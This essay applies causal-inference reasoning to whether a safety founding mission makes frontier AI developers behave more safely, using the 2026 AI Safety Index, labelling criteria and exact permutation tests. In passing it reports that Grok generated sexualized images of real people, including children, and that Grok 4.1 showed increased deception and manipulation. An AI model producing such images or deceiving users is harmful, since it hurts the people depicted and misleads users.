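# Does a safety founding mission cause AI developers to behave more safely?

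## What it would mean for a founding mission to cause safer practice

A founding mission is the purpose a company's founders set out when they start it. A few of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence began with the stated purpose of making AI safe. Anthropic, the best known of them, has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades leading AI companies on how they handle risk. The mission may not be the reason for that grade, because companies with a safety mission may also differ from the rest in their home country, their age, their investors and whether they let the public download their models, and any of these could lead to a better grade.

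The index covers nine frontier developers, meaning companies that build general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI researchers started in 2021, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is best known in AI for its Llama models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai is a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University.

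A developer's safety practice is what it does about risk, as distinct from what it says. Much of it consists of evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it needs before it goes further with a risky model. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that runs evaluations itself. Developers also decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some publish them, so anyone can run and alter the model (open weights). Others keep them and sell access (closed weights). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open weights help research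 and innovation, but users can remove the safeguards more easily, and a developer cannot take a release back.

### The same company without its mission

A safety mission causes safer practice if a company behaves more safely with it than the same company would have without it. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) defines effects through this kind of comparison. Let Y(1) be how safely a company behaves with a safety mission, and Y(0) how safely the same company would have behaved without one. The mission has an effect on that company if the two differ, and the size of the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Outsiders can observe Y(1) for Anthropic, at least in part, but nobody can observe Y(0), because Anthropic without the mission never existed.

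Researchers can't observe how a company with a safety mission would have behaved without one, so they compare the average behavior of companies that have the mission with that of companies that lack it. This works only if the two groups would have behaved alike, on average, had neither had a mission. Random assignment makes that a fair assumption in a medical trial, but AI companies' missions are not randomly assigned.

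Hernán and Robins recommend describing the lottery anyway, as a "target trial", the randomized experiment one would run if one could. Here it might start with forty founding teams that have the money and talent to reach the frontier, give a safety mission to twenty of them at random, and grade all forty some years later. We would have to specify what the twenty receive. It could be a clause in the charter, a legal form such as the public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, or founders who are truly afraid of what AI might do. Hernán and Robins point out that "the effect of weight loss" on mortality is similarly vague until someone specifies how the patients lose the weight, such as by diet or exercise.

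Whether an AI company's founding mission causes safer practice can depend on whether "mission" means only the written text or also the founders' convictions. If it means only the text, the convictions are a separate cause of both the text and the careful conduct, and the text itself may have no effect. If it includes the convictions, the same facts are evidence that the mission makes the company safer. A legislature that wants to require safety charters should consider only the effect of the text. Someone deciding whether to work for a new laboratory can reasonably consider the text and the convictions together, which is also closer to what people usually mean when they credit a mission.

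Companies also watch each other, which complicates the comparison. The standard method assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect the next, but Anthropic's founders hoped to influence their rivals. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes their plan as a "race to the top," in which a safety-minded developer stays at the frontier and its rivals copy its practices. If the plan works, OpenAI and Google DeepMind behave better because Anthropic exists, and the gap between Anthropic and these rivals understates the mission's effect. Dubach notes that the three companies' safety frameworks resemble one another, but that similar regulatory pressure could have produced the resemblance without any copying. The timing is consistent with either explanation, since by METR's account sixteen companies promised frameworks together at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight months after the first one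 appeared.

### Four explanations of the same gap

If developers founded with a safety mission do score higher on safety than the rest, the simplest explanation is that the mission causes the difference. On this account, founders who want AI to be safe hire people who want the same, pay for more evaluations, and hold back a model when the results worry them.

A safety mission and safer practice could also share a common cause. People who carry lighters get more lung cancer, because smoking leads to both. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. For AI companies, a confounder is anything that influences both whether a company has a safety mission and how it behaves, and location is an obvious candidate. A founder in San Francisco around 2021 probably met far more investors and recruits who worried about catastrophic AI risk than a founder in Hangzhou did. California's Senate Bill 53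 also now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Location could thus produce a mission and a framework in the same company even if the mission contributed nothing to the framework.

Observers may also call a company "safety-focused" because it behaves carefully, and stop when it behaves badly. The label would then correlate with safe behavior whether or not the founding mission had any effect. Hernán and Robins discuss the same fault in medical data, where researchers ask people with dementia which drugs they used to take, and the disease distorts the answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by classifying companies only by what their founders wrote before there was any conduct to judge.

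Finally, the scorecard may measure how much such companies like to publish. A company that presents itself as safe has a reason to document everything it does about safety, and a grader who works from documents will find more to reward. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies returned its survey, and returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator grades whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so the score already includes part of the mission that is supposed to explain it.

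This objection has limits. Publishing test results is a safety practice as well as good public relations, because it lets outsiders check the results. Some indicators, such as results on outside safety benchmarks, depend much more on how the models perform than on what the company chooses to write. The four explanations can also all be true, each accounting for part of the gap.

Even a perfect scorecard would be open to selection bias, the distortion that arises when only some companies enter the comparison. *Covariates*, an online textbook chapter, borrows an example from the sociologists Elwert and Winship. Suppose that talent and beauty are unrelated, and that either can make someone a Hollywood star. Among stars, the two will still appear negatively correlated, because a star without talent must have become one through looks.

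The Future of Life Institute mainly picks companies that have released the most capable models, or that used to and are still investing heavily. (It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no top-ten model at the time of selection.) Suppose a safety mission slows a company down, and cautious conduct slows it further. The most cautious mission-driven companies would then fall behind and drop off the list, leaving the less cautious ones, so the comparison would understate the mission's effect.

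### What came before the mission and what came after

A causal diagram helps to distinguish these roles. One arrow runs directly from the mission to safety practice. Each confounder has one arrow to the mission and another to the practice. Mediators are the factors through which the mission acts, so each has an arrow coming from the mission and another going to the practice. The mission's total effect combines all the paths that follow the arrows from the mission to the practice, including those through mediators. The direct effect is the part that bypasses the mediator in question.

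Researchers often "hold a factor fixed" by comparing only companies that share it. This removes a false part of the gap if the factor is a confounder, but a real part if it is a mediator. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, not controlling for things that come after the treatment. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) similarly advises analysts who lack expert knowledge of a subject to at least put the factors in order of time, because later events cannot cause earlier ones.

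A company's home country and founding year are settled before its mission or at the same time, so the mission can't have caused them. Law is harder to classify. California enacted Senate Bill 53 years after most of these companies were founded, so the timing alone would allow it to be an effect of their missions. But the law binds developers whatever their mission, so it belongs with the confounders except to the extent that safety-minded companies helped pass it.

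Weight policy, investors, staff and race position (how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals) mostly take shape after the founding. Companies revise their weight policy over time. OpenAI, for example, released no open-weight model from 2019 until some point after January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Staff choose an employer partly for its purpose, and Dubach counts roughly fourteen researchers who followed Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, out of OpenAI. Race position is a mediator on Anthropic's own theory, since its founders argued that a safety-minded developer has to stay at the frontier.

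That last route may do harm. The mission leads the company to work at the frontier, which costs billions, and the need to earn that money makes the company less cautious. The total effect includes both harmful and helpful routes, so it can be smaller than the direct effect, or even negative.

Dates give only a first sorting of factors into confounders and mediators. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) uses a causal diagram to illustrate that the same factor can sometimes be viewed as either. Investors usually arrive after the mission, and perhaps because of it, but an investor who commits money before the founders write their charter may have influenced what it says.

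### An invented example

Imagine eight developers, each with a safety score out of 100.

| Developers | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Three with a safety founding | Closed | 70 |
| Two others | Closed | 65 |
| Three others | Open | 40 |

The five developers without a safety founding mission average (2 × 65 + 3 × 40) / 5 = 50 points, so the raw gap is 70 − 50 = 20 points. Among closed developers alone, the gap is 70 − 65 = 5 points. Which gap is the effect of the mission?

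Suppose the mission led the three companies to close their weights because their founders thought open release too dangerous. Without the mission, they would have resembled the other five, two of which are closed, and their expected average would have been 50. The mission's effect is therefore 20 points. Five of these are direct, since the mission makes that much difference even to a company that would be closed anyway. The other 15 come from closing the weights. The mission raised the share of closed companies from 40 to 100 percent, and closing the weights adds 65 − 40 = 25 points, so this part of the effect is 0.6 × 25 = 15. Anyone who compared only closed companies would miss three quarters of the true effect.

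Suppose instead that the three started in a city where investors would fund only companies that sell access to closed models, and where safety missions also happened to be popular. They would have closed their weights with or without the mission. Without it they would have scored 65, like the other closed developers, so the mission's effect is 5 points. The other 15 points of the raw gap are due to the investors' funding condition.

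In between, the effect is 5 points plus 25 times the share of the three companies that the mission moved from open to closed. If all three would otherwise have been open, the effect is 30 points, so it can be larger than the raw gap.

The 5 may also be too low an estimate of the direct effect. The two other closed developers had their own reasons for not releasing their weights, perhaps a large parent company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and those reasons may have raised their safety scores too. If so, these developers were unusually careful for companies without a mission. This is selection bias again, and Hernán and Robins list attempts to estimate direct effects among its possible causes.

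Further calculation will not show which explanation is true. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues built four data sets to demonstrate this. In each, the outcome rises by one point for every one-point increase in the supposed cause, which has a correlation of 0.7 with a third factor. The true effect is 0.5 in the data set where that factor is a confounder. In the one where it is a mediator, the true total effect is 1, but adjusting for the factor gives an estimate of zero.

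The history of the eight companies could decide between 20 and 5. The founders may have written about the dangers of open release when they chose to keep their weights private, or they may have promised investors a paid product before anyone drafted a mission. A company that later dropped its mission would be especially informative, because one could see whether it then released its weights.

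## Which developers count as safety-branded

A safety-branded developer presents AI safety as a main reason it exists. Anthropic fits this definition and Alibaba doesn't. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to classify because their founders talked about the dangers of AI while setting out to build it.

A coder, the person who assigns the labels, could use five criteria:

- founding documents, meaning the legal charter and the first public announcement, if they give safety as a purpose
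- the motives that the founders stated around that time
- a legal form that binds the company to safety even when its owners would prefer otherwise
- the way the company describes itself today
- its reputation among outsiders

### The clear cases

Anthropic's charter describes the company's purpose in fairly vague terms. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which Willison (2026) quotes, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. In later versions, the stated aim is humanity's long-term benefit instead. Neither purpose clause contains the word "safety", but the company called itself an AI safety and research company when it announced its first big funding round in May 2021.

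Several former employees say in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some said Dario Amodei also had personal conflicts with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They were recalling events from five years earlier, but their accounts agree with what Anthropic announced in 2021.

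Anthropic's legal form is weaker evidence of a safety founding mission. The founders wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They chose a public benefit corporation, but Delaware law only permits its directors to balance profit against its public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this "legal latitude", which a board can choose not to use. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, was created later, so it can't count as evidence of the founding mission.

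Safe Superintelligence is the other developer that clearly counts as safety-branded. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, started it with two partners in 2024. They said its only goal and product would be a safe AI far more capable than people, and that they would sell nothing before building it.

Five companies clearly do not count as safety-branded. Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's first public investors in 2012 that the company existed to make the world more open and connected. Alibaba's founders wanted to make it easy to do business anywhere. Z.ai's founders wanted machines that think like people, and DeepSeek's founders said they were curious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. Mistral's founders promised open models and a European alternative to the American companies. All five were set up as ordinary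 commercial companies.

The lack of a safety founding mission is less informative for Meta and Alibaba than for Mistral and DeepSeek. Meta and Alibaba started in 2004 and 1999, when their founders had no reason to mention AI. Mistral and DeepSeek started in 2023, when warnings about AI were widely reported, and their founders chose other aims.

### OpenAI

Only some of OpenAI's founding documents mention safety, so what a coder finds depends on which one they read. The certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015, included with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), does not mention it. The certificate gives the corporation's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It adds that the technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation will seek to open-source it "when applicable".

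Three days later the founders announced that they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text that day, and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day. The version now on the company's site (OpenAI, 2015) still carries the original date, but the phrase has become "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A coder who relied on the current page would miss "safely", the most important word. Both versions include the founders' warning about how much AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

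Later accounts link OpenAI's founding to safety, although its 2015 certificate of incorporation mentions neither AGI nor safety. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) says it was founded on the recognition that AGI would bring risks as well as benefits, and that someone must address those risks safely. The Delaware attorney general's announcement in Delaware News (2025) says OpenAI was incorporated in 2015 with a mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, including through its "safe development". Both accounts date from a negotiation over OpenAI's restructuring in which safety was a central issue, so each side had a reason to emphasize safety when describing the founding.

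OpenAI was a nonprofit, a strict legal form that protected its property and income rather than safety. Its certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its purposes, and no private person could take its income. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the restructuring, argues that the founders chose this form because they believed the public would suffer if a company with profit motives developed AGI. On that reading, the nonprofit form was itself a safety measure. Its weakness was that the directors could vote to change the purpose that was supposed to bind them. Under the bylaws filed in 2017, they were the corporation's only members, and the members voted on amendments to the certificate.

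I would not call the 2015 evidence thin, exactly.

The founders' reasons included safety, openness and freedom from investors, so anyone classifying the developer has to decide whether safety counts as a main reason.

### DeepMind

DeepMind's mission statement at its founding in 2010 was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. The statement doesn't mention safety, but the founders were thinking about it. Shane Legg, one of the three, told TIME that he often raised the risks of AGI in conversation to see how people reacted. In 2011 he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Demis Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers into a single team, according to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

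The strongest evidence comes from DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. Another source said all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

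If the report is right, DeepMind's founders bargained for a board, which most sellers never ask for. But Hassabis had tried from the start to protect DeepMind's independence, and a board that included the founders would have served that aim just as well. The agreement also came more than three years after DeepMind was founded.

Google DeepMind is also hard to classify because Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. The AI Safety Index grades the combined laboratory, so a researcher could use the founding of either DeepMind or Google, whose founders said nothing about AI safety in 1998.

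### xAI

Safety is clearer in Musk's stated motives for founding xAI than in the company's documents. TIME's *What to Know About Elon Musk’s New AI Company, xAI* (2023) reported that the company's goal at its launch in July 2023 was to "understand the true nature of the universe". That April, Musk had said he was founding an AI organization to prevent "AI dystopia", though in the same interview he complained that others were training models to be "politically correct". At the launch, he repeated his belief that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, according to Information Age's *Elon Musk has launched his own AI company*.

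Musk proposed a "maximally curious" AI, which he said would protect people because it would find them interesting. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, told TIME that this was "quite naive". Dan Hendrycks, whom xAI listed as its safety-minded adviser, had warned before the launch that another major developer would probably increase the pressure to cut corners. These criticisms don't show that Musk was insincere, but they raise the question of whether a safety mission has to include a plausible plan.

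SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business registry, lists ordinary for-profit articles of incorporation for xAI on March 9, 2023. The Information reported that xAI had become a benefit corporation by late November. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes its purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment". A company could meet that purpose without doing anything about AI risk.

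*OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, May 2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, examined xAI's filings and found that the company had given up that status, contrary to what it had told the public and at least one court.

### The labels side by side

"Disputed" in the table means that a reasonable coder could answer yes or no, and "unclear" means that there is too little public evidence.

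| Developer | Founding documents | Founders' motives | Binding legal form | Self-description today | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Google DeepMind | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| xAI | No | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
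| Meta | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these companies has a "yes" in the legal column, because every legal form they adopted either leaves the directors free to choose whether to prioritize safety or protects something broader than safety.

The top five rows also have people in common. Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, by Hodson's account, and later backed OpenAI. Musk and another OpenAI backer, Reid Hoffman, sat through a meeting of DeepMind's safety board before OpenAI existed, as the *Book review* recounts. Musk went on to start xAI, and the founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence came out of OpenAI. These companies are therefore not five independent tests of a safety mission. Whatever else this circle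 shared, such as access to wealthy donors or an early belief in AGI, comes along with the label. (Membership doesn't guarantee a safety mission. Mistral's chief executive used to work at DeepMind.)

### Founded for safety or marketed as safe

A company's founding documents and its current self-description are separate tests of whether it is safety-branded. Anthropic passes both. Its president, Daniela Amodei, was still stressing its "safety-first" culture at the stock market listing in November 2026, Nolan reports. OpenAI's status is less clear. It has dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as Ebrahim noticed, but still mentions safety when discussing the mission on its website. DeepMind's founding mission left safety out, but the company told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

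Measuring the effect of a founding mission requires classifying developers only by evidence from their founding. Later marketing may be a result of the conduct it is supposed to explain, because a company with good test results can advertise them. It may also be a response to customer demand for safe products. Current marketing would be the right evidence for a customer who wants to know whether safety claims are reliable.

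Reputation is a worse way to classify developers, because outsiders base it partly on conduct. For example, ten developers whose missions have no effect might have safety scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. If observers call the top three "safety-focused" because they behave well, those three will average 90 points and the other seven 40, even though the missions contributed nothing to the gap.

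A developer's reputation for safety can change, as Anthropic's case shows. People working on AI safety counted the company as an ally for most of its history, according to Nolan, but some prominent ones broke with it in 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". If a researcher classifying developers removed Anthropic from the safety-branded group for that reason, any bad conduct behind the criticism would no longer count as evidence against safety missions.

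### Developers missing from the indexes

Safe Superintelligence appears in the table but not in the AI Safety Index. A developer that withholds its models for safety reasons can't qualify based on released models.

Other companies are missing from the current index because they failed. Mustafa Suleyman was DeepMind's third founder and, according to the same *Book review*, the one most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. He co-founded Inflection AI in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, and two years later Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. Inflection's status as a safety-branded developer is arguable, but a coder who starts from the current index never has to consider it.

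These absences don't necessarily make the index understate the effect of a safety mission. A laboratory that releases nothing has little to document and might get a poor grade even if it is genuinely cautious, so adding Safe Superintelligence could shrink the gap between the two groups.

### A procedure for assigning labels

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by doing things in the right order:

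1. List every company that set out to build frontier models, using funding records, and keep those that failed or released nothing.
2. Collect documents from within a year of each founding, in copies made at the time.
3. Write down the rule for the label and publish the labels before looking at any safety scores.
4. Have several coders apply the rule separately, preferably people who don't follow AI, working from texts without company names.
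5. Report the results under every labelling that a reasonable rule supports.

Under the one-year limit, xAI's benefit-corporation filing would count as evidence, but OpenAI's 2017 registration form and DeepMind's agreement with Google would not. The limit would discard some real evidence about DeepMind, but it would also exclude everything that companies and officials wrote after they knew how events had turned out.

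Coders can look more consistent than they are because they agree on easy cases such as Alibaba, which nobody considers safety-branded. Suppose one coder labels Anthropic and OpenAI as safety-branded, and another labels those two plus Google DeepMind and xAI. They agree on seven of the nine indexed companies, or 78 percent. Two coders who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on (2/9 × 4/9) + (7/9 × 5/9) = 53 percent on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement and gives (0.78 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.53, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

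The three hard cases allow eight ways to label the nine companies, but simple rules produce only a few of them. If the legal purpose clause must contain the word "safety", neither Anthropic nor OpenAI qualifies, and there may be no group to study. If a company must have introduced itself as a safety company, only Anthropic qualifies. Accepting any mention of safety in the first announcement adds OpenAI, and also counting companies whose founders voiced fears about AI adds Google DeepMind and xAI, for a total of four. The size of the group affects how likely a given gap in scores is to arise by chance.

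## The 2026 AI Safety Index and the limits of nine companies

Testing whether safety-branded developers behave more safely requires labeling developers as safety-branded or not and scoring how safely they behave. The AI Safety Index is a convenient source of scores because one panel grades nine developers at the same time, and the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence the panel read. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026.

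### How the panel arrives at a score

The institute's staff start by collecting evidence on 37 narrow indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards. They read model documentation, research papers, test results and press reports dated up to June 3, 2026. In April they also emailed the companies 35 questions, mostly about things that companies rarely publish, such as the terms on which outside testers work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

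The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in each domain that they know enough about. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one expert can base a governance grade mainly on the company's legal structure and another mainly on how it treats whistleblowers. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4, an F is 0) and averages the experts' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

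The index weights its six domains equally, even though one has ten indicators and three have four. If an expert also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each indicator on safety frameworks would make up 4.2 percent of the overall score (1/6 × 1/4), and each one on information sharing would make up 1.7 percent (1/6 × 1/10).

The table gives the results next to those of the previous edition, Winter 2025, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025.

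| Developer | Winter 2025 score | Winter rank | Summer 2026 score | Summer grade | Summer rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | C+ | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | C | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | C | 3 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 1.32 | D+ | 4 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 0.88 | D- | 5 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 8 | 0.87 | D- | 6 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | F | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 0.47 | F | 8 |
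| Mistral | not graded | – | 0.33 | F | 9 |

The grades are low because the experts compare each company with a fixed standard instead of with its rivals, which means all nine could in principle fail. To get an A in safety frameworks, for example, a company needs a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, safeguards and accountability.

Some of the gaps between companies' scores are too small to mean much. In the Winter 2025 edition, each domain needed grades from at least three experts. If one of three experts changed one grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would move by 1/3 × 1/6 = 0.056 points, which is more than xAI's 0.05-point lead over Z.ai. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the experts disagreed.

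### The graders' leanings

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that panelists who graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share significant concerns about advanced AI. In a statement the institute released with the scores, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous".

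Bias in the grading affects a comparison between companies only if it favors some over others. If every expert took half a point off every company, the order would stay the same. The experts know which company they are grading, so a reputation for caution could influence how they read an ambiguous document. They may also be more comfortable with a company that talks about catastrophic risk in the same terms they do. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalizes open models.

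The index credits companies for returning the survey and also records whether they endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That indicator doesn't particularly favor the safety-branded companies. Among the graded companies, only Z.ai's chief executive signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but their leaders did not.

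The panel also criticized Anthropic. One expert wrote that its retreat on its safety framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If the panel did give Anthropic extra credit for its reputation, 0.4 points would be enough to explain the company's lead over OpenAI. Explaining its lead over Meta would take 1.34 points, more than a full letter grade in every domain.

### An exact permutation test

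Even if a mission made no difference to a company's score, the safety-branded companies might still land near the top by chance. A permutation test measures how often that would happen if the labels were assigned at random. With only nine companies, one can list every possible assignment and calculate the exact probability.

The steps are:

1. Rank the companies from 1 (highest score) to 9.
2. Add up the ranks of the labelled companies.
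3. List every way of giving the same number of labels to nine companies.
4. Count the ways that produce a rank sum at least as low as the real one.
5. Divide that count by the total number of ways.

Take the labelling that counts Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as safety-branded. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 7, which add up to 10. There are (9 × 8 × 7) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 84 ways to choose three companies out of nine. These are the ones with a rank sum of 10 or less:

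| Rank sum | Ranks of the three labelled companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1-2-3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1-2-4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1-2-5, 1-3-4 | 2 |
| 9 | 1-2-6, 1-3-5, 2-3-4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1-2-7, 1-3-6, 1-4-5, 2-3-5 | 4 |

That makes 11 out of 84, so randomly assigned labels would produce a result at least this strong about 13 percent of the time. This proportion, 0.131, is the p-value. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

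The same procedure gives very different answers for other reasonable labellings:

| Companies labelled safety-branded | Rank sum | Ways at least as good | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 of 9 | 0.111 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 3 | 1 of 36 | 0.028 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 6 | 1 of 84 | 0.012 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 10 | 11 of 84 | 0.131 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | 13 | 7 of 126 | 0.056 |

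Counting only Anthropic as safety-founded can't produce a significant result. Anthropic already has the top score, but a company picked at random from the nine would have a one-in-nine chance of having it. The next two labellings pass the usual significance threshold and the last two miss it, so whether the result is significant depends on whether xAI counts as safety-founded.

Trying all five labellings and reporting the best one also produces "significant" results too often. If the nine companies were ranked at random, at least one of these five labellings would give a p-value below 0.05 in 156 of 1,512 equally likely outcomes, or about 10 percent. This is another reason to publish the labels first.

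Other choices matter almost as much as the labels. Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba count as much as the 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta. Adding up the scores instead of the ranks changes the result for all four companies from 7/126 (0.056) to 4/126 (0.032), which crosses the threshold.

These tests are also one-sided, so they count only outcomes in which the labelled companies do well. But a mission could also make a company less safe by drawing it into an expensive race, which is a decent reason to count equally extreme results at the bottom of the ranking too. Doing so doubles the p-value for Anthropic and OpenAI to 2/36 = 0.056.

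Slight favoritism in the grading would have the same effect. If reputation had raised both companies' scores by 0.3 points, removing that bonus would drop OpenAI to 1.98, behind Google DeepMind, and the one-sided p-value would again be 2/36.

### How xAI changed the answer

In Winter 2025, xAI ranked fourth of eight companies. The ranks of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the three labelled as having a safety founding mission, added up to 7. Only 2 of the 56 possible trios have a sum that low, which gives a p-value of 0.036. Seven months later, the same labelling gave a p-value of 0.131, although nothing about xAI's founding had changed.

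Adding Mistral to the index didn't cause the change. If xAI had stayed fourth among nine companies, the p-value would have been 2/84 = 0.024. If xAI had kept its old score of 1.17, it would have come fifth, behind Meta, whose score had risen, and the p-value would have been 4/84 = 0.048.

The Winter result was already fragile, because only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth. If xAI had finished eighth, the p-value would have been 16/56 = 0.286.

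The most notorious event of those months may help explain xAI's fall. In January 2026, its chatbot, Grok, generated sexualized images of real people. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers who estimated that Grok made about three million such images in under two weeks, including some 23,000 depicting children. xAI first blamed its users. It announced technical restrictions on January 15, but investigators found that people could still make the images in the separate Grok app.

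However, this scandal can't directly explain most of the drop. xAI's overall score fell by 0.52 points, which means its six domain scores fell by a total of about 3.1. It had scored only 0.57 in Winter 2025 in current harms, the domain that covers the images, so it could lose at most 0.57 points there. The scandal may have lowered the experts' opinion of xAI in other domains, but that is impossible to check because the grades are confidential.

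Roughly a third of the drop came from information sharing, where xAI went from 2.20 to a D. It didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Its governance grade fell from a D to an F. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had confirmed in February that it was acquiring xAI. The institute reused xAI's answers from the Winter survey to assess its whistleblowing policy, which it rated 1.0 out of 10.

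xAI's testing also looked worse. One expert found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which had no data on whether its model could speed up AI research. xAI's documentation for the newer Grok 4.1 also showed increases in deception and manipulation.

The oddest part of xAI's fall is the grade for its safety framework, which dropped from a D+ to a D although the document had not changed. The institute's grading sheet dates the latest version to August 2025, before the Winter panel did its grading. The experts may have raised their expectations as other companies improved their frameworks, or lost confidence that xAI would follow its own. The panel had also changed, with two experts leaving and one joining. At least some of xAI's fall may therefore not reflect a change in its conduct.

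### Other labels that pass the test

The five companies with American owners, including London-based Google DeepMind, rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Only 4 of the 126 possible groups of five do as well or better, for a p-value of 0.032. By this test, American ownership is linked to a high score about as strongly as a safety mission is, which makes a low p-value for the mission less impressive.

Whether a company answered the survey predicts its rank even better. The five companies that answered in Summer 2026 took the top five places (p = 1/126 = 0.008). In Winter 2025, the five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai, also took the top five places, out of eight (p = 1/56 = 0.018). Between those two editions, Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh.

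This pattern also deserves some suspicion, since it is visible only after seeing the scores. But there are good reasons to expect it. Companies earn credit just for returning the survey, and their answers give the experts information they can't find elsewhere. Companies with good practices also have more to gain from describing them. The index can't show how much each of these contributes to the pattern.

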